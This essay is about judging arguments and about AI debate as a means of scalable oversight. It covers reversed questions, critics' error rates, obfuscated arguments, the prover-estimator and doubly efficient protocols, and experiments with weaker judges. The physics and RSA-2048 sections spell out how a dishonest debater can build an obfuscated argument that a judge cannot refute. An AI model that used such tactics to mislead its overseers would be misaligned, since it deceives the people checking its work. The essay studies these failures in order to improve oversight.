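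*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models disclosed information in ways closer to what the theory predicts. It also tested DeepSeek-R1 as the sender with a range of models as receivers. DeepSeek-R1 persuaded all of them, though by very different amounts. These receivers are not perfectly Bayesian, as the paper notes, so a large gain could come from well-chosen evidence or from a receiver's poor reasoning. Comparing the gains with the limits above would help separate these two causes.

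*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested whether models understand such games before using them as players. On 62 settings with known theoretical solutions, only two of five models, OpenAI's o3 and the reasoning version of DeepSeek, came close enough to the published results. Experiments with those two supported the hypothesis that the sender's advantage comes from moving first as well as from knowing more. An evaluator may therefore gain by moving first. The judge, for example, raises her share of correct verdicts from 70% to 97% by setting a 90% standard before the prosecutor chooses his investigation.

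*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to replace advance commitment with an explanation, in the message itself, of how the evidence relates to the truth. In the prosecutor's case, this would mean telling the judge that his test implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. If that is true, she has what she needs to apply Bayes' rule. But the prosecutor who secretly ran his test three times could have told her the same thing, so she would still need to check the error rate on cases where she knows whether the defendant is guilty.

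## True answers that lose the both-sides test

An arguer's error rate on questions with known answers is an average, so it can be good even if his method fails badly on some of the questions. Suppose that, on a single question, he makes his best case for the right answer to one group of evaluators and for a wrong answer to a similar group. The question is *reversed* if the wrong answer convinces a larger share of its group (β) than the right answer does (α), which puts the likelihood ratio of being convinced below 1. On a reversed question, an evaluator who credits only winning answers will reject a sound argument, even a valid proof.

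Suppose evaluators accept the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time on ordinary questions, but accept the right answer only 35% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time on counterintuitive questions. If one question in ten is counterintuitive, the average acceptance rate for right answers (α) is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 35%, or 75.5%, and the average for wrong answers (β) is 33%. A tester who saw only these averages would have no reason to suspect that evaluators favor the wrong answer on counterintuitive questions.

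The damage shows when the arguer defends both answers to each question, each to a different evaluator, and the tester credits an answer only if its case succeeds and the other fails:

| Questions | Accept right answer | Accept wrong answer | Likelihood ratio | Tester credits right answer | Tester credits wrong answer | Tester credits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
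| Counterintuitive | 35% | 60% | 0.58 | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Average, one in ten counterintuitive | 75.5% | 33% | 2.3 | 51.8% | 9.3% | 38.9% |

About two-fifths of the wrong answers that the tester credits come from the tenth of the questions that are counterintuitive. Taking a majority vote of more evaluators on each question would make results on the reversed questions worse, because a majority vote makes an error more likely when most evaluators share it.

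### Monty Hall

The best-known example is a probability puzzle, which the encyclopedia article *Monty Hall problem* traces to a letter that Steve Selvin wrote to the *American Statistician* in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when a reader sent it to Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade* magazine. A contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch.

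Vos Savant said that the contestant should switch. His first pick is right one time in three. The host can show him a goat whatever he picked, so he learns nothing about his own door from seeing one. The car is therefore behind the other door two times in three. The wrong argument, that two doors are left and so each has an even chance, is shorter and sounds just as good.

Abakcus' *Marilyn vos Savant* says she received about 10,000 letters about her answer to the Monty Hall problem, nearly 1,000 of them from people with PhDs, and that roughly 92% told her she was wrong. These figures come from a blog and are probably rough. Tedium's *Would I Lie to Monty Hall?* (2021) attributes a letter telling her "You blew it!" to Robert Sachs of George Mason University. Today I Found Out's *The Story Behind the Most Heated, Controversial, and Downright Toxic Debate* reports that another PhD consoled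 her by saying that many of his academic colleagues had been stumped too. The Straight Dope's *On Let's Make a Deal, you pick door 1* includes a letter from a newspaper reader who copied out her correct answer as evidence of a blunder.

The letters are not a both-sides test, so 92% is not an estimate of β. People who agree with a columnist seldom write to her, and nobody was assigned to argue the false case. The mathematician Paul Erdős's reaction is better evidence that the true case can fail to persuade a competent judge. According to Utah State University's account, he rejected a rigorous proof and conceded only after watching a computer simulation.

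The letter-writers had enough information to find the right answer. There are nine equally likely combinations of where the car is and which door the contestant picks, and switching wins in six of them. They had a partial excuse, because the published question, which *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* reprints, does not say that the host must always show a goat. If he had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the chances would be even. (The contestant picks the car a third of the time, and the host then always reveals a goat. The contestant picks a goat two-thirds of the time, and the host then reveals the other goat in half of those cases, which is also a third of the total.) So the popular wrong answer is the right answer to a question that differs by one clause. But vos Savant had already settled the point before the hostile letters came, because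 her answer asked readers to imagine a million doors and a host who always avoids the prize and opens all but one of the other doors.

### Continental drift

Evaluators can also reject a true claim for good reasons. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and since moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when magnetic surveys of the sea floor showed new crust spreading outwards from mid-ocean ridges.

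Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. The measurements Wegener cited for Greenland implied that it moved metres a year, when it actually moves a few centimetres. His opponents could explain the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Someone who heard both cases in 1925 could reasonably have preferred the case against continental drift, since the evidence that settled the matter did not exist yet. A tester who marked down Wegener's argument would have judged it correctly, because it had real flaws even though its conclusion was true.

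### Customs that nobody can defend

Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) extends the worry from single questions to whole subjects. Scott Alexander had praised reasoned debate in an earlier essay as a weapon that favours whoever is right, and here he asks whether it sometimes favours whoever is wrong. If the easy arguments on a subject mostly point one way and the hard ones the other, people who study it will get further from the truth before they get closer. He calls such subjects *epistemic traps*. At fifteen he thought the minimum wage was good, at twenty he thought it was bad, at twenty-five he thought it was probably good, and by thirty he was hopelessly confused.

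One psychiatrist sees a small version of this in his practice. Autistic patients often make repetitive movements and usually can't say why, so a psychiatrist can easily argue them into agreeing that the movements do more harm than good. The patients come to hate the psychiatrists who win this argument, and go somewhere else to make the movements in peace.

A more striking example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* Alexander had just reviewed. Some varieties of manioc, or cassava, release enough cyanide to poison people who live on it. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them. *Epistemic Hell* quotes a passage in which Henrich finds no sign of chronic poisoning among them. The work takes women about a quarter of their day, according to *Cassavas*,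 a forum discussion of the book, and the illness it prevents takes years to appear. A cook asked to defend the two-day wait may know only that her mother did it, while a critic can point out that people who skip it feel fine this month. The critic would win the argument even though he was wrong. Henrich calls practices like this *causally opaque*, meaning that the people who follow them can't readily work out what each step is for.

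Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) retells an account of how ancient Mexicans prevented a vitamin deficiency by soaking maize in a solution made with burnt seashells. Europeans and Americans who ate maize without this treatment suffered from the deficiency for centuries. According to official statistics, three million Americans fell ill, and up to 100,000 died.

But no one in either case records an argument that talked people out of the custom. Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022), in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products*, write that rural Africans soon learned to detoxify cassava by drying and fermenting it after it reached them in the sixteenth century. Some farmers skip steps because they are rushing their crop to market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from apple seeds, potato buds, and nutmeg junkies*. Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, adds that people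 may have made a fair trade, accepting some poisoning in return for many hours of freed labour and a crop that grows where others fail. He also objects that Henrich hand-picked an example in which people would have trouble noticing the harm by reasoning.

The same objection applies to Alexander's examples, since he chose subjects on which he already thinks he knows the answer. A reader who disagrees with his claim that Congress deserves much higher pay, for example, will think that public debate reached the right answer. A narrower point survives the objection. A custom can be worth keeping even if nobody who follows it could win an argument for it, so losing the argument is poor evidence against the custom.

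### Why the true case loses

Three different causes can produce a reversal, and they call for different remedies.

*A strong wrong prior.* Suppose an evaluator initially gives the true answer a 5% chance and accepts whichever answer she thinks more likely. An argument that multiplies the odds of the true answer by 10 raises its probability to about 34%, so she still rejects it. The wrong answer starts at 95%, so she accepts it even after an argument with no content. An experimenter who counts acceptances records a clear loss for the true answer. One who asks for her probability before and after each argument will see that the argument for the true answer multiplied its odds by 10, while the argument for the wrong answer didn't change them. Reversals like this come partly from how the experimenter scores the test.

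But a strong prior can also distort a reader's judgment of an argument. Someone who is sure a conclusion is false may take a valid argument for it as a reason to doubt the premises. Philosophers call this the Moorean shift, and the essayist Gwern considers it a powerful reply to metaphysical proofs whose conclusions are extremely unlikely and whose premises have little support. It didn't work against vos Savant's argument, because her premises were the rules of the game.

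A judge without background knowledge of chemistry can't tell a true statement about cyanide in manioc from an invented one. This alone would only bring α and β closer together. Their order reverses when the false case also fits what she already knows, such as that her neighbours eat boiled roots and look healthy.

*Length.* An evaluator who follows each step of an argument 95% of the time, with independent lapses, will follow a 20-step argument all the way through only 36% of the time, and a two-step argument 90% of the time. In Alexander's example, the longer argument is that paying every member of Congress and cabinet secretary $1 million would cost each American about $2, and would repay this many times over if it attracted even slightly better candidates. His opponents on social media need only say that single mothers are starving.

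### Whether to stay unconvinced

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander advises an evaluator who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field to keep her prior. This applies even when an argument's conclusion is true. He says he has never heard a coherent argument against the claim that we live in a simulation, or met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have filtered them. The obvious objection is that this rule preserves whatever the evaluator already believed. If all *Parade* readers had followed it, they would have kept believing that the chances in the Monty Hall problem were even.

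Alexander's argument assumes that the evaluator can't tell the difference, which can be tested by measuring α and β. The assumption is false for the ordinary questions in the table, where the ratio is 2.7, and an evaluator who ignored every argument would throw away good evidence on nine questions in ten. It is close to true wherever the two rates are about equal. The source of her prior also matters. Alexander could take his from archaeologists, but the letter-writers' belief about the doors came from intuition, and many professors shared it, so deferring to the professors would not have helped.

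The charge of prejudice is strongest when the evaluator treats a failed argument as evidence against its conclusion. The average rates justify this, because a case fails to convince 24.5% of the time when the answer is right and 67% of the time when it is wrong, so a failure takes her from 50% down to 27%. On a counterintuitive question, the rates are 65% and 40%, and the same failure should take her up to 62%. By using the average rates there, she treats weak evidence for the claim as strong evidence against it. Staying at 50% would have been a much smaller mistake.

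Believing claims because they lose arguments would be a worse mistake. Cranks can also say that their theories fail only because they are counterintuitive, and some cranks persuade qualified people. Velikovsky's followers included credentialed scientists, some of whom thought he was "perhaps the greatest brain that our race has produced", according to the London Review of Books. If 5% of the counterintuitive claims put to an evaluator are true, a claim's failure to convince her raises its probability only to about 8%. So when she suspects that the true answer is the less persuasive one, she does best to leave her belief roughly where it was. That may not be enough if she has to make a decision, as when a minister must approve or refuse a reactor.

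### What the remedies cost

*Abstaining* means recording "not settled" instead of "false". Suppose a tester abstains on any question where nearly everyone starts out sure of the same answer, and that out of 100 questions these are 8 of the 10 counterintuitive ones and 20 of the 90 ordinary ones. The wrong answers she credits then fall from about 9 to 5 and the right ones from about 52 to 39, so she loses roughly three right answers for each wrong one she avoids.

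Using evaluators' confidence to decide when to abstain could mislead on a reversed question. The people who wrote to vos Savant were very confident, as were many of the participants who answered wrongly in the study by Jones and colleagues. Giving more weight to confident human ratings could backfire for the same reason. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists whether such weighting would improve the training of AI systems among its open research problems.

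UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a version of debate for a judge who is wrong on a small share ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a share ε of the questions the debaters could ask. If both have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces. The rule therefore lets fewer false claims through, but it also rejects every true statement that depends on a handful of human judgments, because Bob can replace exactly those.

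The proposal also depends on which questions one counts. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask could be wrong about most of the questions that skilled debaters steer her towards. It is also unclear how to set ε, since many of the questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, which its proposer admits "isn't amazing".

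*Teaching before judging* works better when evaluators lack knowledge than when they hold a strong wrong prior, since many of vos Savant's readers had her million-door example and still wrote to correct her. The arguer is also the teacher, so he can teach whatever makes his answer look right. A tester can guard against this by fixing the lesson before assigning sides and measuring α and β again afterwards. If the lesson raises both by the same amount, it has made evaluators easier to persuade but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

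Letting evaluators teach themselves is not reliably better. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which 106 freelancers judged an AI model's answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. All of them could research the answers online, and half also got guiding questions from the same model. The questions gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The freelancers did not hear arguments for assigned sides, and they knew that the model was usually right, so the result bears more on self-directed research than on a planned lesson.

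*Splitting the case into steps* helps with long arguments. If five people judge each step and the majority decides, they judge each step of the 20-step argument correctly 99.9% of the time, and the whole argument about 98% of the time, up from 36%. This takes 100 judgments instead of one, and it assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, which they won't if a step is itself counterintuitive. In the Monty Hall problem, nearly all the disagreement is about whether the host's choice changes the odds on the first door. Splitting the argument identifies that step but doesn't persuade anyone that the odds stay the same, and the false step "two doors remain, so the chances are even" also looks fine on its own.

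Many real cases don't divide into a chain, because they consist of many overlapping pieces of evidence, and an evaluator who treats the pieces as independent will be too confident. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI systems to do safety research, argues that existing methods of splitting up a task may fail partly because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Some arguments also have a flaw that nobody can locate, however finely they divide the argument.

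*Asking for a prediction* changed Erdős's mind when a proof had not. Suppose an evaluator gives vos Savant's answer a 5% chance, then plays the game 100 times, always switching, and wins 67 times. That result is about 360 times as likely if switching wins two-thirds of the time as if it wins half the time, so she should now be 95% sure. She doesn't need to be good at judging arguments, as long as the game is fair. Alexander's proposal to try reforms on a small scale before adopting them widely applies the same idea to customs. But a small trial of quicker ways to cook manioc would have to run for years before anyone fell ill, and measurements can also be badly wrong, as Wegener's figures for Greenland were.

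*Scoring by type of question* means reporting α and β separately for each type. With only five evaluators on each side of every question, the wrong answer would get more acceptances on about 69% of the counterintuitive questions in the example and, by chance, on about 2% of the ordinary ones. A tester with 100 questions would flag eight or nine, of which seven would be real reversals. To apply the separate rates to a new question, the tester must identify its type before knowing its answer, using things such as how sure people are before they hear any argument, how long the cases are, and how much specialist knowledge they need.

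Her set of questions with known answers is also biased, because it contains truths that were eventually accepted, like drift, but none that people still reject. It therefore probably understates how common reversals are. Arguers who can choose their questions make this worse. In the example, the average likelihood ratio reaches 1 when two-thirds of the questions are counterintuitive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that optimisation will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

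## What surviving a critic shows

An evaluator who can't check an argument herself can give it to a critic. If the critic finds no flaw, she can conclude that there is none only if the critic would probably have found one had it existed. For example, the lack of a refutation is not evidence that a report is correct if nobody has read it.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has built an account of evidence on this premise. Under her *severity requirement*, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. The requirement resembles sensitivity, but it applies to the test rather than to the person who forms the belief. It must also be applied to one kind of mistake at a time. For example, a proofreader who finds no errors in the report of a drug trial may have tested its spelling severely, but has not tested whether the drug works.

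Mayo doesn't use severity to assign a probability to the claim, but an evaluator who has to act on the claim needs one and can work it out from the critic's error rates.

### One critic or several

Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, and the critic catches 70% of flawed arguments and wrongly faults 10% of sound ones. Out of 200 arguments, 90 of the 100 sound ones and 30 of the 100 flawed ones survive. An evaluator who sees an argument survive should be 75% sure that it is sound.

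If three critics with these rates make their mistakes independently, only 2.7% of flawed arguments get past all of them, and an argument that survives should make her about 96% sure it is sound. Together, though, they wrongly fault 27% of sound arguments. If the three critics always reach the same verdict, the second and third add nothing and she should stay at 75%. Three copies of one AI model may be closer to this case than to the independent one.

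Most panels of critics fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of flawed arguments have flaws that no critic can see, so critics fault these arguments only as often as sound ones. Each critic catches 85% of the rest, which keeps the overall catch rate at 70%. Three critics now bring her to only 83%, and so would three hundred, because the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of flawed arguments whose flaws no critic can see.

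| Critics | Sound arguments that survive | Flawed arguments that survive | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Three, independent | 72.9% | 2.7% | 27 | 96% |
| Three, identical | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Three, blind to the same fifth of flaws | 72.9% | 14.9% | 4.9 | 83% |
| One, who misses 90% of the flaws that remain | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

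In the last row, she learns nothing from a case's survival. An arguer can come close to this result even with the original critic by trying up to ten drafts and submitting the first that draws no objection. If the critic judged each draft independently, a flawed case would then get through 97% of the time, so she should ask how many drafts the critic saw.

She also needs to know how often the critic faults sound arguments, which the corrective conversation in Costello and colleagues' experiment couldn't show.

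### Debate as a way to match the critic to the arguer

A critic weaker than the arguer will tend to miss flaws in the argument. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, introduced debate, an oversight method that would address this by using a second AI system, as capable as the first, as the critic. The method rests on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

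The debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle what is left without following the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The critic replies that one line of the trace relies on a library that doesn't behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the documentation is for another version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed.

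A critic can quickly narrow a dispute to a single step. If an argument has a million steps, the author can state where things stand halfway through, and the critic picks the half he thinks contains a mistake. After 20 such choices, one step is left. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

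Winning a debate is also a way of passing a test in Mayo's sense, though the test may not be severe. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that winning is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played the AI debaters. The debaters knew physics, and the judges were online workers who mostly did not. At first, dishonest debaters won by evading questions or changing what they claimed to have meant, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could question a "copy" of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who didn't know what had happened since, and expose any inconsistency. But the researchers found no rule that stopped what they call *obfuscated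 arguments*, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

One of their physics questions was about a ball on a string. Suppose the ball is circling a thin pole, with no gravity or friction, and the string winds round the pole so that the circle shrinks. The ball keeps the same speed, because the string always pulls at right angles to its motion. A dishonest debater who has to argue that it speeds up might proceed like this:

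1. He points out that a spinning skater speeds up when she pulls in her arms. The honest debater has an answer, which is that the string pulls towards the side of the pole and not its centre, and this cancels the gain that a skater gets.
2. He switches to a claim about a number. At first, the ball takes one second to go round. He claims that once half the string has wound up, a turn takes less than some time *t*, and that this proves that the ball has sped up. One of these two statements must be wrong. At constant speed, a circle half the size takes 0.5 seconds. If *t* is 0.4, the claim about the time is false. If *t* is 0.6, the claim is true, but it doesn't prove that the ball sped up.
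3. One line of arithmetic shows the honest debater which statement is wrong. So the dishonest debater chooses a quantity that neither of them can easily calculate, such as the pull on a slightly stretchy string after the ninth turn. The honest debater still knows that one of the two statements is wrong, but he can only guess which.
4. The dishonest debater supports each statement with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds of this, he has about a thousand small claims. At least one is false, most may be true, and neither debater knows where the false ones are.

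This follows Barnes and Christiano's recipe. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, would probably be true if his answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He repeats this until he either reaches the truth by luck or has collected enough false assumptions to defend his answer easily.

An honest debater who can't locate the mistake in a long argument can say only that the argument has many steps and that each has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, a judge who checks a step will nearly always find it correct. If a thousand-step argument contains one mistake, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If she started out thinking the argument was equally likely to be correct or to contain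 one mistake, finding none should raise her confidence that it is correct from 50% to 50.3%.

The judge could find honest arguments hard to trust even if no opponent lied about them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument for two of their questions and already had around 30 claims in each. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side, and they thought this was probably an unreasonable requirement. Small doubts multiply, as lapses did in the 20-step argument, so an argument with 60 independent steps, each 96% likely to be right, would have only a 9% chance of being right at every step.

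Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could find the factors. They don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that the quick test is much easier than finding factors. They found the arguments about physics harder to expose.

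They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws would make them wrong. Suppose an argument with a thousand steps fails only if at least 300 are wrong. If it did fail, ten random checks would find a mistake at least 97% of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that the argument holds.

### Doubly efficient debate

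*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with obfuscation by making the arguer write out the whole argument in enough detail that a patient human could check every step. The critic reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An arguer who claimed that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out every division, which he couldn't finish. If he finished an argument that contained a mistake, the critic could find it by going through the steps.

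The name refers to the method's efficiency for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

Human judgments are noisy, so the paper also covers judges who would give different answers on different occasions. Suppose an arguer reviewing the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes one study as flawed. He has to state how likely a human is to agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, the judge asks a number of human raters, and the arguer wins if about three-quarters of them agree with him. In this version, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, whatever the dishonest debater does, so the likelihood ratio of one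 debate may be as low as 1.5. If the evaluator runs the debate 101 times and follows the majority, she will be right about 98% of the time.

The guarantee has strong conditions:

- *A complete argument exists.* Some human could, with enough time, have checked the whole thing. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% sure of far more answers than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.
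- *The debaters can predict human judgments accurately*, since they have to know in advance which steps people would accept.
- *Small changes in the judgments make only small changes to the answer.* If a shift of one point in how often people say yes can move the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of human judgments needed grows with K².

The published protocol needs about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed judgment when K = 1, though this number doesn't grow with the argument. The figure comes from a proof meant to show that a fixed number is enough, so a practical version would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

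The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes that people make consistently. If most raters would accept the wrong step in the Monty Hall argument, the judge will accept it too.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out a whole argument takes a lot of work, so the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to debates that explore only part of one. In its method, *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find a flaw. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she got the direction right.

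Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers that could be its smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob knows from the quick test that the number isn't prime, but he doesn't know where the factor is. He says that Alice's main claim is certainly false, and that each range has a 90% chance of not containing the smallest factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. The judge can therefore reject Alice's claim even though nobody has found the factor.

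A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. If the claim depends on a thousand steps, he can call it false and still give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Each of his estimates is only 0.1 percentage points off, so an honest Alice has only tiny errors to point out.

The guarantee for true claims therefore requires the argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 600 out of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a random 150 are wrong, each of the 600 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its thousand steps has a ρ of 1,000. The lower ρ is, the bigger the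 lie that Bob must tell about at least one smaller claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all the smaller questions herself can earn a positive average reward against any Bob. They also prove that, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her average reward to about what she earns by being right, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. He needs more computing power than she does, but only by a limited factor. That factor rises steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round, since it includes a term that is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

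The method is therefore safer for rejecting false claims than for accepting true ones. If the only argument for a true claim is delicate, Alice will lose with it. The paper suggests that debaters could use a proof checker for mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability by how far the probability of each smaller claim changes *given the others*, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found that this didn't work. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each claim taken separately.

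| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who gets the last small step right | With perfect play, the honest debater wins |
| Doubly efficient debate | A complete argument that a human could check, and debaters who can predict human judgments | The honest debater wins against an opponent with unlimited power, or at least 60% of the time if judgments are noisy |
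| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument whose parts Alice can settle (needed to accept true claims, not to reject false ones) | Over many questions, correct answers earn more on average; any one verdict may be wrong |

Later papers examine whether these conditions are needed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies stability as *fractional block sensitivity*, a standard measure of how easily changes to the inputs of a yes-or-no function flip its output. Its protocol is meant to be *instance-optimal*, meaning about as efficient as possible for each particular problem, not only for the hardest ones. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols with a single prover, and no opponent, for computations that rely on something opaque, like human judgment. The 2023 paper used two debaters partly because the classic theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail for such computations.

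These guarantees apply only to the answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the exchange led the judge to believe.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The proofs assume that the debaters play well and the judge gets the last step right. Experiments show how far real models and people fall short of this. In the first experiments, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In later ones, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in consultancies with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

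The best-known result of this kind comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). After a debate between two stronger models, AI judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, which is encouraging because in consultancy a more persuasive arguer tends to make judges less accurate. But the judges had not seen the text the questions were about, so the debaters could help by showing them the right passage. Debate has less of an advantage when judges can read the text themselves, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

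*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues found a pattern that may explain some of this. They tested five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. The critic helped in three pairings, and in those it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge, so, like a second identical critic, it had little to add.

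The judges also responded differently to the critic. In the three successful pairings, they worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of the debates they judged correctly. In the other two, they did this less often when there was a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it instead summarised what the two sides had said. The same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that checked, so it's unclear from this experiment which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

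Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Surviving a second and third round with the same critic added little, since the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw them reached the same verdict as judges who didn't in 94% to 99% of cases. At least on the programming problems, a second consultant didn't help the way a critic did, because it argued for an answer without checking the first consultant's work. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts, so the later rebuttals might still be useful in training.

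The judge matters as well as the critic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges began with different prior beliefs. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not consistently help weaker AI judges.

### Letting the debaters concede

In a standard debate, each side must defend its answer to the end, even if it would otherwise switch to the other's. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this rule. Two models look for the source of their disagreement, and after each exchange either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker judge reads the transcript and answers the question.

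The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one of them was right.

| How the judge decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the better of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have been right half the time, so the debates did not help these judges choose between them. Disagreement resolution did better, but was slightly worse overall than always believing the better model, and the result depended on the models. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, against 64.4% for the better model alone. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, against 64.9%.

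The judge contributed little. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and when they did, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. So on more than a third of the questions, both models must have agreed on a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

A concession is good evidence only if models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers report how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers during the exchanges, and from those figures we can work out a likelihood ratio for each model's concessions:

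| Model | Gave up its answer when it was wrong | Gave up its answer when it was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, so its concessions were useless as evidence. Kimi's were the most informative, which is consistent with its pair's better result. An evaluator who sees one model persuade another should therefore check how easily the second model concedes.

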